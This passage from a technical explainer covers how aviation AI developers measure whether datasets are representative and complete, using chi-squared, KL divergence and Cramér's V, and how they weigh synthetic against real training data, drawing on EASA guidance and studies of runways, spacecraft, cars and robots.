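To check representativeness, engineers compare the data with the target distribution. They divide a parameter's range into k bins. Let n be the number of images, pᵢ the target share for bin i, Oᵢ the number of images actually in that bin, and qᵢ = Oᵢ/n. Three common measures are the chi-squared statistic, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Cramér's V:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

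D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

V = √(χ²/n)

The chi-squared test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference between the observed and expected counts. The data fail if χ² exceeds a critical value, which depends on the number of bins, and the test needs an expected count of about five or more in each bin. The KL divergence is zero when the data match the target shares and grows most where a bin has a large target share but few images. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from χ², so it measures how large the difference is rather than how strong the evidence for it is.

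In the invented test set from the first section, 1,000 of the 20,000 images had low sun, compared with 30% of the airline's images. With 30% as the target, the set should contain 6,000 low-sun images. The formulas give χ² = 5,952, D = 0.32 and V = 0.55. With two bins, the critical value for χ² at the usual 5% level is 3.84, so the test correctly rejects the data.

Suppose engineers correct the set until 29% of the images have low sun, close to the target. With 20,000 images, χ² is 9.5 and the test still rejects the set. With 2,000 images and the same 29%, χ² is 0.95 and the set passes. V is about 0.02 in both cases. A developer who relies on the chi-squared test is therefore more likely to fail the check after collecting more data, even if the proportions stay the same.

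V also has a practical meaning, because it limits how far the mismatch can move the measured failure rate:

|failure rate on the test set − failure rate on the target mix| ≤ V × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the failure rate between bins, weighted by the target shares. The limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and assumes that the failure rate within each bin stays the same. In the illustration, the detector fails on 0.5% of clear images and 8% of low-sun images, so s is about 3.44 percentage points. Multiplying s by the unrounded V gives 1.875 points, which is exactly the difference between the 0.875% failure rate in the test report and the 2.75% rate in service. The limit is always exact when there are only two bins. A developer who can tolerate an error of 0.3 points would need V below about 0.09.

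An empty bin makes KL divergence infinite, because the formula divides by qᵢ = 0. The first DLR study, on representativeness, therefore gives each empty bin a share of one in a million before computing D. A single empty bin with a target share of 1% then adds about 0.09. With a share of one in ten thousand, it would add about 0.05. Because the choice is arbitrary, the study uses one value for all parameters and records it.

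### What happened with 1.97 million rows

Stefani and colleagues tried the three measures on 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of two collision-avoidance networks, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS (which advises turns). The simulated encounters began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft started its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before closest approach. Nobody had collected these data to be representative, so the study is a trial of the measures and a poor guide to how good such datasets usually are.

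The researchers had no operational data to set targets, so they used expert assumptions. They assumed a normal distribution for vertical speed because aircraft rarely climb or descend at extreme rates. They assumed a uniform distribution for time to closest approach because a recorder running at a fixed rate captures about the same number of rows each second.

They then tested the chi-squared method on time to closest approach, which should have passed easily. The variable failed by many orders of magnitude with every number of bins they tried. With so many rows, the test detects deviations far too small to matter. The test also assumes independent samples, but rows from the same simulated encounter follow closely on one another, so the effective amount of data is smaller than 1.97 million rows. The researchers dropped the test and kept the other two measures.

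| Network and parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
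| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The altitude data cover the permitted range well, but in the wrong proportions. They fill almost 90% of the bins and span 93% of the range, yet most are within 500 ft of zero, while the target distribution spreads out to about 2,800 ft either way. The KL divergence of 1.04 is more than twice the study's failure threshold of 0.50, but the V of 0.17 counts as "good". Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence.

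The two measures probably appear to disagree because of how V was scaled, which weakens the study's argument that engineers need both. By the study's formula, χ² equals nV². For the vertical network's time to closest approach, V is 0.0013, so χ² should be at most about 3. The critical value with 100 bins is about 123, so the data should have passed the chi-squared test easily, but they failed. The published figures would be consistent if the software had divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, as a common variant of Cramér's V does. Under the published formula, V for altitude would then be about 1.7, and altitude would fail on both measures.

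Under the study's final rule, engineers first check that every bin contains at least one row, and they look at the KL divergence and V only if this check passes. Altitude, own vertical speed, bearing and relative heading fail the first check. The other four parameters fill all their bins and score "excellent" on both measures. So for these data, the two measures never changed the verdict from counting empty bins.

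The thresholds are rules of thumb, and EASA prescribes none. The researchers derived those for V by dividing Cohen's conventional effect sizes for the behavioural sciences into finer steps. They want tighter limits for parameters that matter more for safety but have not yet set them.

The targets are a bigger weakness. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real close encounters concentrate near small differences in altitude, so the "fail" is partly due to a target that was too broad. The simulated altitudes may have been closer to reality than the study's assumption. A high divergence means that the data and the target disagree, but engineers still have to find out which one to correct.

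### Earlier attempts: ForMuLA and MLEAP

The ForMuLA report (2023), by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, had the opposite problem with the chi-squared test. According to the first DLR study, ForMuLA concerned a model that predicts a component's remaining useful life. ForMuLA compared the time the aircraft spent in each flight phase with normal target distributions, using chi-squared as the main test and three others alongside it. The result was unreliable because the dataset was small and some bins had few or no expected samples. ForMuLA also found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match, and that changing the significance level could change the verdict.

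To assess completeness, ForMuLA divided the ODD into parts and checked that each contained enough examples. According to the second DLR study, ForMuLA demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye and did not specify how fine the parts should be. The DLR method improves on this with an explicit ratio and a list of gaps. However, it requires only one example in each part, and ForMuLA's requirement of enough examples is better for estimating failure rates.

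MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a broader two-year project for EASA by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. It then tried selected methods on small practice datasets, on larger ones and finally on data from three aviation tasks, which were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

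No method isolated even a few of those factors. The consortium calls the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis, though it found most of them useful and dismissed only a few. The methods gave results for tables and images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech were not helpful. DLR likewise found the formulas easy to apply but the resulting numbers hard to interpret.

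MLEAP recommends using the trained model as well as the ODD to identify what data is needed. The ODD guides collection before training, and the model's behaviour afterwards can reveal gaps in the data. If the runway detector does badly at coastal airports, for example, engineers may discover that "water beside the runway" belongs in the table of parameters.

### What parameter-by-parameter checks miss

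A dataset can match the target for every parameter and still have the wrong combinations, which is the strongest objection to these checks. Suppose 30% of landings have low sun, 20% have haze and the two are independent, so 6% have both. A test set could have low sun in 30% of its images and haze in 20%, but no images with both, and D and V would still be zero for each parameter.

If the detector fails on 40% of images with low sun and haze and on 1% of all others, the failure rate in service is

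0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 40% = 3.34%

while the test set gives 1%. A pairwise coverage check would reveal the missing combination, but adding one image would satisfy it and leave the estimate almost unchanged.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their representativeness study covers only single parameters and leaves combinations to the completeness check. Engineers can also apply the same formulas to pairs of parameters. In the example, the four combinations of low sun and haze give V = 0.33, which is "poor" on the DLR study's scale. Eight parameters need only 28 such comparisons, which require no new images. Setting the target is harder, because engineers need to know how often two conditions occur together. They can work this out for sun and visibility from hourly weather records and a timetable, but probably no airline has records that combine sun position with dirt on the lens.

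Factors that nobody listed are harder to check. EASA accepts that statistical tests on quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness may be too shallow for images, and says it is impossible to codify every possible background. A runway dataset could pass every check in the table and still contain hardly any images of airports surrounded by snow-covered fields.

One remedy is to compare the images themselves. EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that returns the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. In a simple version, engineers train a second model to tell test images from images taken in service. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between them. The images need no labels, so the check takes little work once the product is flying.

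This does not fully answer the objection. The second model may pick up a harmless difference, such as the file format, or miss a rare one that matters. It also needs images from the real camera, which the developers of Φ-Sat-1 did not have before launch. Until such images exist, the list of parameters depends on the experts who wrote it. The checks are still worth doing because they find omissions that are easy to fix, but passing them is only weak evidence that the data resemble what the system will encounter in service.

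### What the rules ask

EASA's 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance. Besides the objectives for parameters and data quality, it asks developers to collect data in line with the ODD (DM-01), verify them throughout development (DM-07) and confirm at the end that the test set covers the whole ODD (DM-08). For completeness, it suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes and counting the data points in each. For representativeness, it names the chi-squared test as one possible method, though a developer with millions of rows would have good reason to propose another. It advises developers to set the requirements for a method before choosing one, so that they do not choose a test because their data pass it. It also says that test data should ideally be real.

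Developers have to revisit the data requirement when a product will be used somewhere new. EASA gives the example of a function approved for one airport that needs approval for another. The developer has to examine how the ODD's boundaries differ, collect data that covers the differences and verify the datasets again, though the quality requirements for the data can stay the same.

EASA is preparing binding rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The proposed third issue of the concept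 paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations where no person is present.

NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and in particular to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 10 in that section requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, so far as its purpose requires. For example, a car detector trained only on data from Karlsruhe and sold in Lisbon might not meet this requirement. The article sets no numerical threshold, and a developer would still have to choose parameters,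 targets and measures.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

However, much embedded AI is not directly subject to Article 10. Aircraft and road vehicles remain under their own safety laws, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, so Article 10 would affect the runway detector through rules such as those EASA is now drafting. Car makers are in a similar position under the EU's vehicle approval laws.

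The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The developers of a European counterpart to the US Air Force's target-recognition program would therefore have no duty under Article 10 to show that their data included the right viewing angles. The armed forces buying the system would have to write that requirement into the contract.

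## How much synthetic and how much real data should go into training?

If a data requirement calls for a low sun in 30% of the training images but doesn't specify their source, engineers can photograph low-sun approaches, render them, or do some of each. Published experiments do not support any single ratio of synthetic to real data. In most of them, synthetic data helped a lot when real data were scarce and less as the amount of real data grew.

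"Ratio" can mean the proportion of real to synthetic data in the whole dataset or in the small batches the learning algorithm trains on, and engineers can choose the two separately. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real images and 99,000 rendered ones, so 1% of the images are real. If half of every batch is real, the real data have a weight of 50%, and each real image is used 99 times as often as each rendered one. The number of real images depends mostly on the budget, but changing their weight requires only another training run.

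### Making synthetic data

Physics-based rendering starts with a 3D model of a place, its materials and its lights, and computes how light reaches a simulated camera. The same model supplies the labels. If the model leaves something out, such as lens flare or worn paint, the images will be inaccurate but may still look convincing.

The satellite map services that Bougacha and colleagues used are simpler than flight simulators. They lay photographs over a model of the terrain, so they cannot show clouds or changing weather and have little support for night scenes, all of which flight simulators can show. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 150,000 images and kept about 110,000. The discarded images included some with the camera inside a hillside and others of runways with missing markings or surfaces that rose and fell every few tens of metres. Other faults are harder to see. Ducoffe and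 colleagues warn that Google does not disclose how its Earth Studio tool combines and adapts satellite images, which could introduce biases.

In domain randomisation, engineers vary colours, textures, lighting and camera position at random, often far beyond what occurs in the world, so that the model has to rely on features that stay the same, such as shape. *How much real data do we actually need* (Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019) cites a car detector that other researchers trained this way. It did about as well as one trained on images that closely imitated the KITTI driving data, but the second detector may have been at a disadvantage because its training set had only 2,500 images. The ranges of variation are hard to choose, because ranges that are too narrow miss real conditions and ranges that are too wide can remove useful clues. For example, random runway markings would teach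 a detector to ignore the striped threshold that every runway in its ODD has.

Engineers can also alter real recordings, for instance by adding haze or pasting in a rendered vehicle. The Φ-Sat-1 developers altered Sentinel-2 images to resemble those of a new camera. The background stays real, but a pasted object may have the wrong light or noise, and the model can learn to detect signs of pasting instead of the object. In an experiment that Nowruzi and colleagues cite, adding rendered cars to real street scenes stopped improving the detector after a certain number of images, and putting too many cars in each scene made it worse. Alteration also cannot recover what the original camera did not record, such as the far side of a building.

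A generative video model learns from existing recordings to produce new ones, often from a text description or a starting frame. Developers call it a world model if it also predicts how the scene responds to actions. A generative video model can produce scenes that nobody has built by hand, but it usually has no explicit three-dimensional scene from which to compute labels. Somebody would have to mark the runway corners in each generated frame, and the runway might change width from one frame to the next. The model may also depict a condition poorly if it was rare in its training data.

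*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using video generation and world models for tasks that physics simulators handle poorly, such as those with liquids or soft objects, but leaves this to future work. Its experiments used a conventional simulator, so the ratios it reports may not carry over to generated video.

### A limit on the error

*A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, gives an upper limit on the error a model makes on one kind of data after training on another. For a yes-or-no task such as "is there a runway in this image?", with synthetic training data and real deployment data, the limit is

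real error ≤ synthetic error + D + λ

D measures how different the two kinds of image are for the type of model in use. Any two models of that type disagree on some fraction of the synthetic images and some fraction of the real ones, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of synthetic error and real error that any single model of the type can achieve. It is high when the two sources conflict. For example, if the labels on the synthetic images include runways just outside the ODD and the labels on the real images leave them out, λ stays high however realistic the synthetic images look.

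Training on more synthetic images can lower the synthetic error, but it leaves D and λ unchanged.

The same theory covers training on both sources. Let w be the weight of the real data, so that training minimises

w × real error + (1 − w) × synthetic error

Let ρ be the share of the images that are real. The trained model's real error then exceeds the best achievable error by at most about

A √(w²/ρ + (1 − w)²/(1 − ρ)) + 2(1 − w)(D + λ)

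A shrinks as the total number of images grows and is larger for more flexible models. The table shows how w affects the two parts when 1% of the images are real.

| Real weight w | Multiplier on A | Multiplier on D + λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

A low weight on the real data uses all the images but accepts nearly all of the mismatch. Raising the weight reduces the mismatch but makes the result depend more on the few real images. The best weight rises as more real images become available. Past a certain number of them, the limit is lowest at w = 100%, which means ignoring the synthetic data.

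That last conclusion is too pessimistic, because the formula describes a worst case. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, argue that such limits understate the advantage of weighting. For a large neural network, the limit is often above 100%, so engineers cannot use it to choose a ratio.

### What synthetic samples are worth

Jain and colleagues also work through a simpler problem that has an exact answer. Suppose someone wants to estimate an average from n real measurements with a variance of 1. They also have m synthetic measurements with the same variance, but the synthetic average is off by a bias b. If they combine the two averages with weight w on the real one, the expected squared error E is

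E = w²/n + (1 − w)²(b² + 1/m)

With the best choice of w, this becomes

1/E = n + 1/(b² + 1/m)

With real measurements alone, 1/E is simply n. The second term is therefore the number of real measurements that the synthetic ones are worth. For a bias of 0.1 the values are:

| Synthetic measurements | Worth in real measurements |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 100 |

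With a bias of 0.1, even unlimited synthetic data is equivalent to at most 100 real measurements. It would double the effective size of a set of 100 real measurements but add only 1% to a set of 10,000. Halving the bias to 0.05 would raise the maximum to 400.

The weight given to real data matters as much as the quantity. With unlimited synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is 50% with 100 real measurements and 99% with 10,000. Pooling 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic measurements without weighting them gives an error of 0.00255, about the same as 392 real measurements alone and far worse than using all 10,000 real measurements alone. The best weight depends on the synthetic data's bias, which nobody knows in advance, so engineers have to choose the weight by checking results on real data kept out of training.

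This calculation is an analogy for training a model and does not predict how much a runway detector will gain. The average is one number with one bias, whereas rendered images may show the shape of a distant runway accurately but flare very inaccurately. They could then be as useful as thousands of real images for learning runway shape and useless for learning flare. The formula also assumes that every real measurement is relevant to the quantity being estimated. If a real dataset has no images of haze, even crude synthetic haze may be better than none.

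A neural network can also learn to treat its two data sources differently instead of averaging them. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that robot-control models learned to tell simulated images from real ones and behaved differently in each setting. Such a model may benefit from biased data without adopting all of the bias.

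Jain and colleagues propose a formula for predicting the error of trained models more directly. Let R(n) be the avoidable error after training on n real samples, S(m) the avoidable error on real data after training on m samples from the other source, and S∞ the value that S(m) approaches with unlimited samples. The avoidable error of a mix is then approximately

(1 − w)² S∞ + [(1 − w)² (S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + w² R(n)^(1/β)]^β

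The exponent β describes how quickly the error falls as real data are added. With β = 1, R(n) = 1/n, S(m) = b² + 1/m and S∞ = b², this formula becomes the one for the average. Engineers would train on each source separately at a few sizes, fit the curves and then predict the best weight for any mix.

The researchers tested the formula by training on film reviews from two websites, two collections of small photographs, and records of 3,580 women and 3,640 men with cancer. It predicted the error well for most combinations, but the second source in these tests was always real data collected elsewhere. Their other tests used artificial numbers. No test used rendered images, so a developer should check a few of the formula's predictions before relying on it.

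### Cars and pedestrians

Nowruzi and colleagues trained a small detector suited to embedded computers on three real driving datasets, using up to 13,000 images from each. They then kept only 10%, 5% or 2.5% of the real images and added synthetic ones from a video game, the CARLA driving simulator or Synscapes, a photorealistic collection. They either mixed the two kinds of image or trained on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones (fine-tuning). They tested each detector on 2,000 real images from the matching dataset.

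The table gives results for a combination of KITTI and Cityscapes, another German driving dataset, with the video game as the synthetic source. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects the detector finds. The values are low because they are averages over many thresholds, some very strict.

| Training data | Person precision | Person recall | Car precision | Car recall |
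|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real images | 0.390 | 0.121 | 0.624 | 0.364 |
| 10% of the real images | 0.333 | 0.085 | 0.578 | 0.311 |
| Game images mixed with 10% real | 0.425 | 0.116 | 0.586 | 0.301 |
| Game images, then fine-tuning on 10% real | 0.351 | 0.154 | 0.595 | 0.373 |

The detector fine-tuned on a tenth of the real images found slightly more cars than the detector trained on all the real images, but its precision was slightly lower. The mixed detector had higher precision for people than the detector trained on all the real images.

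Nowruzi and colleagues conclude that adding synthetic data could save a great deal of labelling, but their full results are less favourable to mixing. They tested 27 combinations of real dataset, synthetic source and amount of real data. In 26 of them, the detector trained on mixed data had lower car recall than one trained on the same few real images alone. Fine-tuning raised car recall in all 27. A likely reason for the mixed detectors' lower recall is that real images made up at most 10% of the mix and got no extra weight, so the synthetic images dominated the training. The experiment shows that unweighted mixing can lower recall, but not how well mixing with a tuned weight would have worked.

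The game images often gave better results in the mix than the photorealistic ones, and the researchers conclude that variety matters more than photorealism. Training on all three synthetic sources together and then fine-tuning on 1,500 real images did better than using any single source on two of the three real datasets.

Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, estimated how much real data synthetic data could replace by fitting a curve to detection performance at different dataset sizes. Mixes with 5–20% real data reduced the need for real data the most, by up to 70%, with no loss of performance. In this best case, a developer who would otherwise need 10,000 real images could use 3,000 and add between 12,000 and 57,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic images helped most when they showed kinds of object underrepresented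 in the real data, which is consistent with the idea that the value of synthetic data depends on what the real data lack.

### Runways, spacecraft and radar

There is much less evidence for runway detection, because few labelled real images are public. The first LARD collection has 14,433 training images, all synthetic, from 32 runways. Its test set includes the 103 hand-labelled frames from real landings. Some of these show five runways that also appear in the synthetic training set, so testing on them separates the effect of rendering from the effect of an unfamiliar airport. However, the paper that introduces LARD gives no detector scores, and the real set is small. If a detector failed on 10 of the 103 images, its true failure rate could be from about 5% to 17%, even if the images were independent.

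For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues compared mixes of synthetic sources. They trained five detectors on images from one generator each, five on images from all but one generator, and one on images from all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others, so it had probably learned that simulator's textures and runway models. Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source.

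Training on all five generators may help partly because the combined set has about five times as many images as a typical single source, but quantity cannot explain why the X-Plane detector transferred so badly. Every test image was synthetic, so the results do not show how the detectors would perform with a real camera. The results do suggest a useful check for developers who have no real images yet: leaving one generator out of training and testing on it. A detector that fails on an unfamiliar generator will probably also perform poorly with a real camera.

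Spacecraft developers often have to train without any labelled real images. A craft that removes debris or services a satellite must estimate the other object's position and orientation, or pose. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) calls it impractical to collect images in space with labelled poses. The SPEED+ dataset therefore pairs 60,000 labelled renderings of a satellite called Tango with 9,531 unlabelled photographs of a half-scale model (*Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2022). ESA and Stanford University used it for a 2021 competition in which competitors trained on the renderings and the organisers measured their accuracy on the photographs.

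With no real labels to add, researchers have tried other ways to close the gap:

- *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) trains one network on several related tasks, so that it learns features they share instead of quirks of the renderer.
- The 2022 paper on unsupervised domain adaptation has the network label the photographs itself and then train on the labels that seem reliable. This can reinforce mistakes if the network is confidently wrong.
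- *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap* (2024) reuses SPEED+ to study how far altering the training images helps a detector find the satellite.
- *SPIN* (2024) reports that more realistic rendering narrows the gap in pose estimation. Realism may matter more here than it did for Nowruzi and colleagues, since a pose depends on fine detail and finding a car does not.

The SPEED+ photographs are a stand-in for pictures taken in orbit. A network that does well on them can handle the change from rendered images to laboratory photographs, but it must still handle the change from laboratory photographs to pictures taken in orbit.

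SAMPLE, a radar dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, pairs measured images of military vehicles with synthetic images of the same vehicles from matching angles. It is well suited to experiments that mix real and synthetic data because engineers can replace a measured image with its synthetic counterpart without changing the vehicle, the angle or the number of images. Any consistent change in accuracy then comes from the synthesis. By contrast, when Nowruzi and colleagues added game images to German street scenes, the streets, the cars and the amount of data also changed.

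### Robots trained on both

Two robot studies varied the weighting of synthetic and real data in training and tested the resulting models on real hardware. In both, the model learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly.

Maddukuri and colleagues trained a robot arm on 50 real demonstrations of each of three kitchen tasks, and a humanoid robot on 20 of each of three tabletop tasks. They added thousands of simulated demonstrations, which a program produced by cutting up and recombining a few dozen that people had performed in simulation. Some came from simulations built to resemble the real task, and others from a general collection covering many tasks. The table compares training on real data alone with training on a mix of all three sources.

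| Task | Real only | Real and simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% |
| Arm: close a door | 10% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 85% |
| Humanoid: move a milk carton | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour a ball | 65% | 90% |
| Average | 45.3% | 83.2% |

The average gain is about 38 percentage points, 15 of which come from the door task. Over the other five tasks, the average gain is about 27 points, which is still large. The simulations built for the task gave an average success rate of 81.1% without the general collection. The general collection gave 76.8% according to the paper, but the six published success rates average 73.5%.

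The weight had a strong effect. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, the robot did best when 99% of the training samples came from simulation, succeeding in 95% of trials. Raising the simulated share by less than one percentage point, to between 99.5% and 99.9%, reduced success to as low as 60%. *HyperSim* (2026), another robot study, also keeps the simulated share just below 100%.

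Camera position mattered too. When the simulated camera no longer roughly matched the real one, success fell from 95% to 70% for the cup task and from 67% to 56% for the sink task. A rough match was enough, since the simulation left out the fisheye distortion of the humanoid's real camera. For the runway detector, this suggests that engineers should render images with the planned mounting angle and field of view before refining textures.

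Wei and colleagues studied one task in more depth, in which a robot arm guided by two cameras pushed a T-shaped block to a target position. Trained on real data alone, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with 10 demonstrations, 10 of 20 with 50, and 20 of 20 with 150. When simulated demonstrations were added, the best results were 14 of 20 with 10 real demonstrations and 19 of 20 with 50. With 150, adding simulated demonstrations lowered the score slightly, but within the margin of error.

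Choosing the best of several mixes after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, especially with only 20 trials each. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mix of the two kinds of data beat real data alone, so adding synthetic data clearly helped.

To run more trials, the researchers replaced the real robot with a second simulator that differed from the first in lighting, physics and the way it was controlled. They could then test each model 200 times. Success rose with the number of simulated demonstrations and then levelled off, and it took more data from the target setting to raise it further. The error in the predicted movements followed

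error ∝ (simulated demonstrations)^(−0.285) × (target demonstrations)^(−0.587)

Doubling the simulated demonstrations therefore cut this error by about 18%, while doubling those from the target setting cut it by about 33%. Quadrupling the simulated demonstrations would give about the same improvement as doubling the target ones. The exponents apply only to this task, but a developer could run the same experiment on runway images to find out which kind of data to buy next.

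Wei and colleagues also found that accurate physics mattered more than appearance. Giving both simulators the same physics improved performance by 15.5%. Making them look identical while the physics still differed made the model slightly worse, apparently because the images no longer showed which set of movements to use. Performance recovered when the model received a label stating which simulator each demonstration came from. The finding about physics may not apply to the runway detector, which only predicts a bounding box and does not move objects. A label marking each image as rendered or real could still help if the two kinds of image are annotated under slightly different rules.

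### Mixing or fine-tuning?

Nowruzi and colleagues got better results by training on synthetic data and then fine-tuning on real data than by mixing the two. Wei and colleagues found that mixing worked better, both on a real robot and in simulation.

The weight given to real data in mixed training probably explains much of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues tried several weights for each mix and compared the best with fine-tuning, whereas Nowruzi and colleagues left the weight equal to the share of real images. The amount of real data also differed. A model fine-tuned on 10 demonstrations can easily memorise them and lose what it learned in simulation, which is less likely with 1,300 varied street scenes.

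Fine-tuning is practical for products sold in many places because a developer can train once on synthetic data and then adapt the model to each region with a small local dataset, as Nowruzi and colleagues suggest. But the model may get worse in conditions missing from the local data. If the real images show only clear weather, fine-tuning the runway detector on them could undo what it learned from rendered haze. Mixing real and synthetic images keeps the haze in the data throughout training. Wei and colleagues also tried mixing first and fine-tuning afterwards, which did not consistently help.

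Trying both methods is cheap compared with collecting the data, so a developer has little reason to settle the question in advance.

### For and against mostly synthetic training

Synthetic data can cover conditions that are rare, dangerous or impossible to record. Acubed, an Airbus unit, photographs airports across the United States from a test aircraft and adds simulated night scenes, low visibility and unusual aircraft attitudes. Its article *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight* cites an Airbus study in which synthetic data improved the detection and identification of aircraft by 20%, but does not explain how the study measured this, so the figure is weak evidence.

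The robot experiments give better support. Maddukuri and colleagues left out the real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with it there. Adding simulated demonstrations that covered the middle raised success from 43% to 100% on the humanoid and from 11% to 28% on the arm. For objects that the real demonstrations did not include, success rose from 10% to 80% and from 33% to 50%. A developer is in a similar position if the runway detector must handle a crosswind approach that no test aircraft has flown.

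The main argument against synthetic data is that a renderer's errors do not average out. If the renderer omits lens flare, the flare is missing from all 99,000 images, and rendering another million won't help. Synthetic data also cover only the conditions someone thought to simulate, while a camera on a real aircraft records snow-covered fields and construction work whether or not anyone listed them. The benefit of adding synthetic data also shrinks as real data accumulate, as it did for the robot arm with 150 demonstrations.

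These arguments mostly concern different conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A developer may have thousands of real images in clear daylight and forty with a low sun. Rendered images can add little to the clear set but a lot to the low-sun one, provided that they show the sun's effect on the lens realistically. It therefore makes more sense to choose a ratio for each condition than one for the whole dataset. But the renderer is also most likely to be wrong in low sun, and only real low-sun images can reveal whether it is. If there are only forty, most of them may be more useful for testing the detector than for training it.

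### Finding the ratio by experiment

Before training, engineers should set aside real images for validation and testing, divided by airport. They should report the chosen mix's score on the test images, because the best validation score out of many mixes would overstate the detector's performance.

They can then train on real images alone and on synthetic images alone, to see what each source contributes. After that, they can vary the weight of the real data, for example 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, and repeat this with a quarter, a half and all of the real training images. Each detector should train for the same number of steps, so that a larger dataset does not also mean longer training. A few runs should test fine-tuning. The most promising settings are worth repeating with different random starting weights, because two runs on the same data can differ. Wei and colleagues' error bars for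 their real robot do not include this variation.

Choosing the mix of synthetic and real data by its average result on the validation set can lead to the wrong choice. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The validation set has 19,000 images in clear light and 1,000 in low sun, while 30% of the images in service have low sun, as in the earlier airline example.

| Real weight | Failures, clear | Failures, low sun | Average on validation set | Average in service |
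|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 20% | 2.43% | 7.05% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 9% | 0.74% | 2.91% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6% | 0.87% | 2.22% |
| 100% | 0.8% | 10% | 1.26% | 3.56% |

Giving real data a weight of 10% produces the lowest average error on the validation set, but a weight of 50% produces the lowest failure rate in service. With 1,000 low-sun images, the difference between error rates of 6% and 9% is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. With 100 images, it would be only 0.8 standard errors, and engineers could not tell which mix was better.

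In this example, the developer could also weight the data differently for each condition, using mostly synthetic images for clear light and giving real low-sun images more weight. The developer can use the runs with fewer real images to decide what to do next. If low-sun failures keep falling as real images are added, recording more low-sun approaches is worthwhile. If they also fall with more rendered images, rendering is the cheaper next step. If more rendered images make no difference, the developer should improve how the renderer handles the sun before rendering more.

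## How do you plan a campaign to collect real data?

If the training experiments show that the runway detector needs more real images, someone has to fly a camera to real airports and label the images it records. Flights are expensive to repeat, so engineers decide in advance where and when to fly, what to record with each image and which images to reserve for testing. They also forecast how many images they will need, although experiments show that these forecasts can be far off.

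### Sites, seasons and aircraft

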